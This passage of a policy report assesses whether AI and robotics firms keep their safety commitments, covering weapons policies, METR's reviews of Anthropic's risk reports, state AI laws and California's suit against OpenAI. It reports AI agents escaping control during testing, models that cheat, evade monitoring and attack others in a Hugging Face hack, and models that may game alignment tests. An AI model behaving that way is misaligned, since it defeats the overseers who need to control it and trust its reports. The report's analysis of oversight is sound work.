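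Musk didn't promise any specific action or say whether the limit would apply to later versions. The prototype that Tesla showed in 2022 weighed about 161 pounds, which makes it harder to overpower, though Tesla later reduced the weight. In December 2025, the company released a video of the robot, now called Optimus, running in a laboratory. Some robots at a Chinese competition in August 2026 ran 100 meters faster than Usain Bolt did in his record run, Baptista reports. Bolt averaged 23 miles an hour, so those robots ran at more than four times Musk's original limit.

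Because those robots were not Tesla's, they aren't evidence that Musk broke his word, but they show how quickly his assurance could become obsolete if Tesla decided it had to match its rivals. As of August, Tesla had displayed prototypes of its own robot for years without mass-producing it. The verdict is "cannot be judged", because people can't test whether they could outrun or overpower a robot that isn't on sale, and Musk did not commit Tesla to keeping it slow.

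Tesla could easily make a promise that buyers can check, because speed and strength are among the simplest abilities to measure. It could promise that the motors in its household robots will never be able to push them above five miles an hour, and a buyer could check the top speed with a stopwatch. A limit in the motors would be safer than one in the software, which an update or a hacker could remove. Factory robots might need to move faster, but Tesla could sell those as a separate model.

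### Robots that build robots

Self-replication can also be physical, with robots building more robots, and Adcock treats this as a goal. In March 2025, Figure announced a factory with an initial capacity of up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and planned to use its own robots on the production line. That October, Adcock said, "We're building a new species", according to OODA Loop's *We're building a new species, not robots*.

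No robotics executive appears to have publicly named physical self-replication as a reason to stop. The omission is less alarming than it would be for software, which can copy itself onto existing machines. A robot would need someone to deliver the motors, batteries, chips and magnets for each copy.

Suppose that 1,000 humanoids could each assemble another in a month, and the new ones immediately did the same. After a year there would be about 4.1 million. But if suppliers could deliver only 12,000 sets of motors in that year, there would be only 13,000 humanoids, however fast they worked. The suppliers could also stop delivering. Even Ghost Robotics, which has tried to move its supply chain out of China, struggles to avoid Chinese magnets and some metal parts.

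A red line would become more useful as robots took over the suppliers' work too. Companies could track this by publishing how many hours of human labor go into each robot, including the labor in its parts. If the figure fell from 200 hours to 100, people would still be doing much of the work, but if it fell to one, a factory could expand with almost nobody there to object. A company could promise to pause expansion at ten hours until an outside inspector had confirmed that people could shut down the production line and its suppliers. The ten-hour threshold is arbitrary, but setting any threshold in advance would be better than waiting for someone to notice how little human labor was left.

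### Weapons policies at AI companies

AI developers have also made promises about weapons, and two of the largest have loosened theirs. Google published its promise in 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The company listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

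Google removed the list in February 2025. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to protect people and support national security. The argument is respectable, and an army that defends a democracy needs good software. But Google could have used it to justify specific exceptions, such as missile defense, and kept the rest of the ban. The closest verdict is "rewritten before it fell due", but it fits imperfectly because a flat ban applies from the day a company announces it, and critics of Google's government contracts would dispute that Google had kept this one.

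In January 2024, OpenAI deleted an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules, but it still forbade customers to use its services to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules that allowed for national security work, such as helping to secure software. There was a case for changing the old wording, which would have barred an army hospital from using ChatGPT to schedule appointments. But the new wording required someone to decide which military uses amount to helping an army fight.

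### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with nobody involved in the decision. It refused to give way and lost a contract worth up to $200 million. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk.

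Dario Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is conditional. In a public statement, he wrote that such weapons might be critical to national defense, but that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. He also wrote that the weapons would need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist, so better reliability alone would not satisfy him. His objection to mass domestic surveillance has no such condition. He considers it incompatible with democratic values, and a more capable model would make such surveillance easier.

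This reverses the usual form of a conditional red line, because Anthropic would *lift* a restriction once its models were good enough. Like many of the others, it is imprecise, because Amodei did not specify how reliable a weapon must be. Suppose that soldiers wrongly attack 15 of every 1,000 targets and an AI system wrongly attacks 10. The system is better on average, but if all its copies share a flaw, they could make the same mistake in a hundred places before anyone corrected it. The type of mistake matters too. A system could be excellent at identifying tanks and still shoot people who are giving up. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons may struggle to recognize surrender, which can depend on context and intent.

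The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not have a veto. American policy already requires legal review and realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Many people would also be uneasy if a private company could switch off part of an army because it disliked an operation. But Anthropic was declining to sell a product for two purposes, as suppliers routinely do, not claiming a right to approve each operation, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

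It did so within hours. OpenAI announced an agreement that allowed all lawful uses, and said it shared Anthropic's two concerns. Its contract barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, so if it stopped requiring human control in some cases, OpenAI's restriction would no longer apply to them. Anthropic's version would have remained in force until Anthropic agreed to change it.

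Anthropic's promise is rated "kept" because the company gave up a contract and much government goodwill to honor it. The criticism is that the promise covers too little. The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military used Claude, partly to help identify targets, in its strikes on Iran at the end of February, hours after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it. If people approved each target, this did not cross Anthropic's line. But that approval can mean very little. An officer who had to approve 500 targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than a minute for each, and might end up trusting the machine almost completely.

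Those numbers are hypothetical, and the real ones are probably secret. Anthropic's line is clear enough that someone in the command center could tell whether the military had crossed it, but that person works for the military, which is Anthropic's customer. Unitree's case looks different only because Chinese state television wanted people to see the robots. If the army had kept the cameras away, outsiders might still believe that nobody had armed one.

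OpenAI said it would run its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, with its own security-cleared staff involved. This should let it see more than a company that just hands over its software. A stronger contract would also require the military to record how long a person spent on each target before approving it, and let a cleared inspector from outside both organizations read the records.

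## Who checks, and what a broken promise costs

Inspectors with access to company records could settle many disputes about these promises, but few AI companies have given them that access. Most outsiders have to judge a company by what it chooses to publish. California's AI safety law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for a company caught breaking its own safety framework.

### Scores from public evidence

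In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI safety from 15 companies, and Apple joined them the next year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. The researchers looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

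Much of what Anthropic and OpenAI promise at their higher thresholds is better security. The 16 companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. The companies had never promised to publish details of their security, and doing so might help thieves. Some of the 16 also largely don't develop models.

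A company can also earn a point without doing much. For example, the companies promised to reward outsiders who report flaws. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review of the first year, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". He also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test their models for self-replication, which the commitments explicitly mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

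The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgment. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence covering 37 indicators, gathered up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got the top grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers could weight the indicators within each subject as they liked. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or some gave a B and others a D.

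The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own. This is plainly true of Anthropic but less clear for OpenAI. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical threshold was still in force when the index came out in July, although the company had added a clause about rivals the year before. A month after the index came out, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra.

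Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, because customers who download the weights choose their own safety controls (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). This objection may be fair for some indicators, but a company can publish a safety framework whether or not its weights are open, and Mistral had not published one. Axios also reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its worries. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly rejected OpenAI's defense of GPT-5.3-Codex.

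A bigger problem is that the Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. California's attorney general has since alleged that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). If this is true, anyone grading OpenAI on its public record would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

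### What METR could see

METR has reviewed evidence that the public can't see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

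They also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the evidence in it supported the conclusions, but they could not independently check whether that evidence was accurate or complete. Anthropic also had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. An unused veto still matters, because the public might never learn about a review that a company blocked.

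METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI would take over AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15. Few outside bodies have come this close to concluding that a model had reached a trigger.

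METR's opinion has no formal effect, since Anthropic makes the final decision. Other experts can't easily form their own opinion either, because Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment that METR published alongside the review. METR had also criticized the previous Risk Report, from February, writing in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to keep selling Claude Opus 4.6.

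More access would not solve all of this. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. An accountant can ask a bank whether a company has $10 million in its account, but there is no equivalent way to confirm that a model is unlikely to escape. Good results on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on them.

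### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies design their own safety practices and lets the government check their claims, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It can rewrite the framework at any time but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require an outside audit, and only the attorney general can sue for the $1 million penalty.

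New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In each state, the companies write the frameworks and can update them.

New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

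Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to write, follow and update a safety framework, and generally to let independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They give the framework to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises them, but they don't have to publish all of it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

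These laws make it riskier to break a promise than to weaken it in advance. When xAI deleted its limit on lying, for example, California could require the company to publish the change and give a reason, but not to keep the limit.

Congress could also override the state laws. Gallagher reports that the White House recommended this in March 2026 without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

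### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy was the obvious document to use to comply with it. But just before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead. The Midas Project complains that this document is much thinner. Gallagher says it defines levels of risk but doesn't commit Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. SB 53 therefore requires Anthropic to follow only the vaguer of its two policies. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident began with models in internal testing, and Nathan Calvin of Encode says Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding rules about models the company uses only internally.

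Amodei replied to Calvin in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei defended both the compliance framework and the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

Companies need some flexibility, because they may promise more when some of their promises aren't legally binding. Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days in 2024. If that deadline had been in a legally binding framework, disclosing the lapse could have exposed the company to a fine, and its lawyers would have had good reason to remove as many deadlines as they could.

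But this doesn't explain why Anthropic left out safeguards it already has and intends to keep. It could have put its ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse in the compliance framework without much new work. The omission will matter more if other companies copy it, because an auditor checking a company against a vague framework will almost always find that the company followed it. The Illinois audits could have this problem. California may be able to address it, since the level of detail in frameworks is one of the choices that Ziosi and colleagues say the state makes as it implements the law.

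### California sues OpenAI

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53, and the Midas Project's accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex has not led to a public case. The law didn't cover the Hugging Face hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This may be partly because SB 53 generally requires a company that loses control of a model to report it only if someone is hurt or killed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake.

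The state has used older laws instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, and sued on November 16. The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Bonta argues that the company's safety promises were deceptive because it was developing models that it knew would cheat, evade monitoring and attack others (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

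Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person a company misled. At 100,000 people, each defendant would owe $250 million. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices.

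If he wins, companies may have to treat every public statement about safety as potential grounds for a lawsuit, including policies that SB 53 doesn't cover. That would make Anthropic's second framework less useful as legal protection. It would also give companies a reason to say less about their safeguards, since a company that has never described them is harder to accuse of misleading anyone.

### Fines and revenue

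The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That is about $4.2 billion a month. The table assumes that delaying a new model by a month would cost OpenAI only 5% of that month's revenue, because most customers would keep using the old model.

| Cost | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
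|---|---|---|
| Largest fine for one violation in California | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| Largest fine for a repeat violation in New York | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| A month's delay, if it costs 5% of revenue | $208 million | 1.5 days |
| Largest fine under the EU's AI Act, at 3% of revenue | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

California would have to prove more than 200 violations before its fines cost as much as the delay, so a company that cared only about money would release the model even if it were certain to be caught. The European fine could deter the company if it thought it had more than about a one in seven chance of paying in full.

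Keeping a promise can cost a company far more than the state fines for breaking one. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost in February was worth up to 200 times California's maximum fine. Companies also care about things such as their reputation, their staff and the risk of stricter laws.

### When the government stops a release

In June 2026, the US government overrode Anthropic's decision to release a model. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and then released a version with more safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 under an export-control directive that cited national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

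The order showed that, in this case, someone had a hand on the plug, as Eric Schmidt had said "somebody" should. It also came much faster than Bonta's lawsuit, which he filed almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The order kept Anthropic's Fable models off the market only temporarily, and anyone could use Fable 5.2 by November.

But "national security" is a much vaguer trigger than anything in OpenAI's or Anthropic's frameworks. The government hadn't published its criteria, so Anthropic couldn't test Fable 5 against them before release, and outsiders can't tell whether officials would treat a rival's model the same way. The Pentagon punished Anthropic in February for restricting its models too tightly, and four months later another department intervened because the company had released one.

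### Who should write the standards?

SB 53 doesn't dictate what a framework must contain, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has called that arguably a strength. He thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. xAI's limit on lying supports his view, because if California had written that limit into law in August 2025, the legal version would have been out of date within a year. xAI has since changed how it grades the test.

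Gallagher agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write technical standards, but doesn't think companies should write the ones that apply to them. She points to accounting. In the United States, a nonprofit called the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for companies' accounts, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. The board can update its rules without waiting for Congress, and a company can't change them after a bad quarter.

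Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version with more competition. The government would choose the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a serious cyberattack. It would then license private bodies to work out how companies should achieve them, and those bodies would compete for the companies' business. This could produce better methods faster, but companies would be tempted to choose the most lenient body. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks selling mortgage securities could shop around for the best rating. The government would have to be willing to revoke a license.

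Independent standard-setters would still face Cotra's problem, because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks well. They could start with rules that don't depend on settled science, such as requiring companies to publish, before testing a model, the score that counts as reaching a threshold. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have left readers guessing how close Astra was to a High rating for self-improvement.
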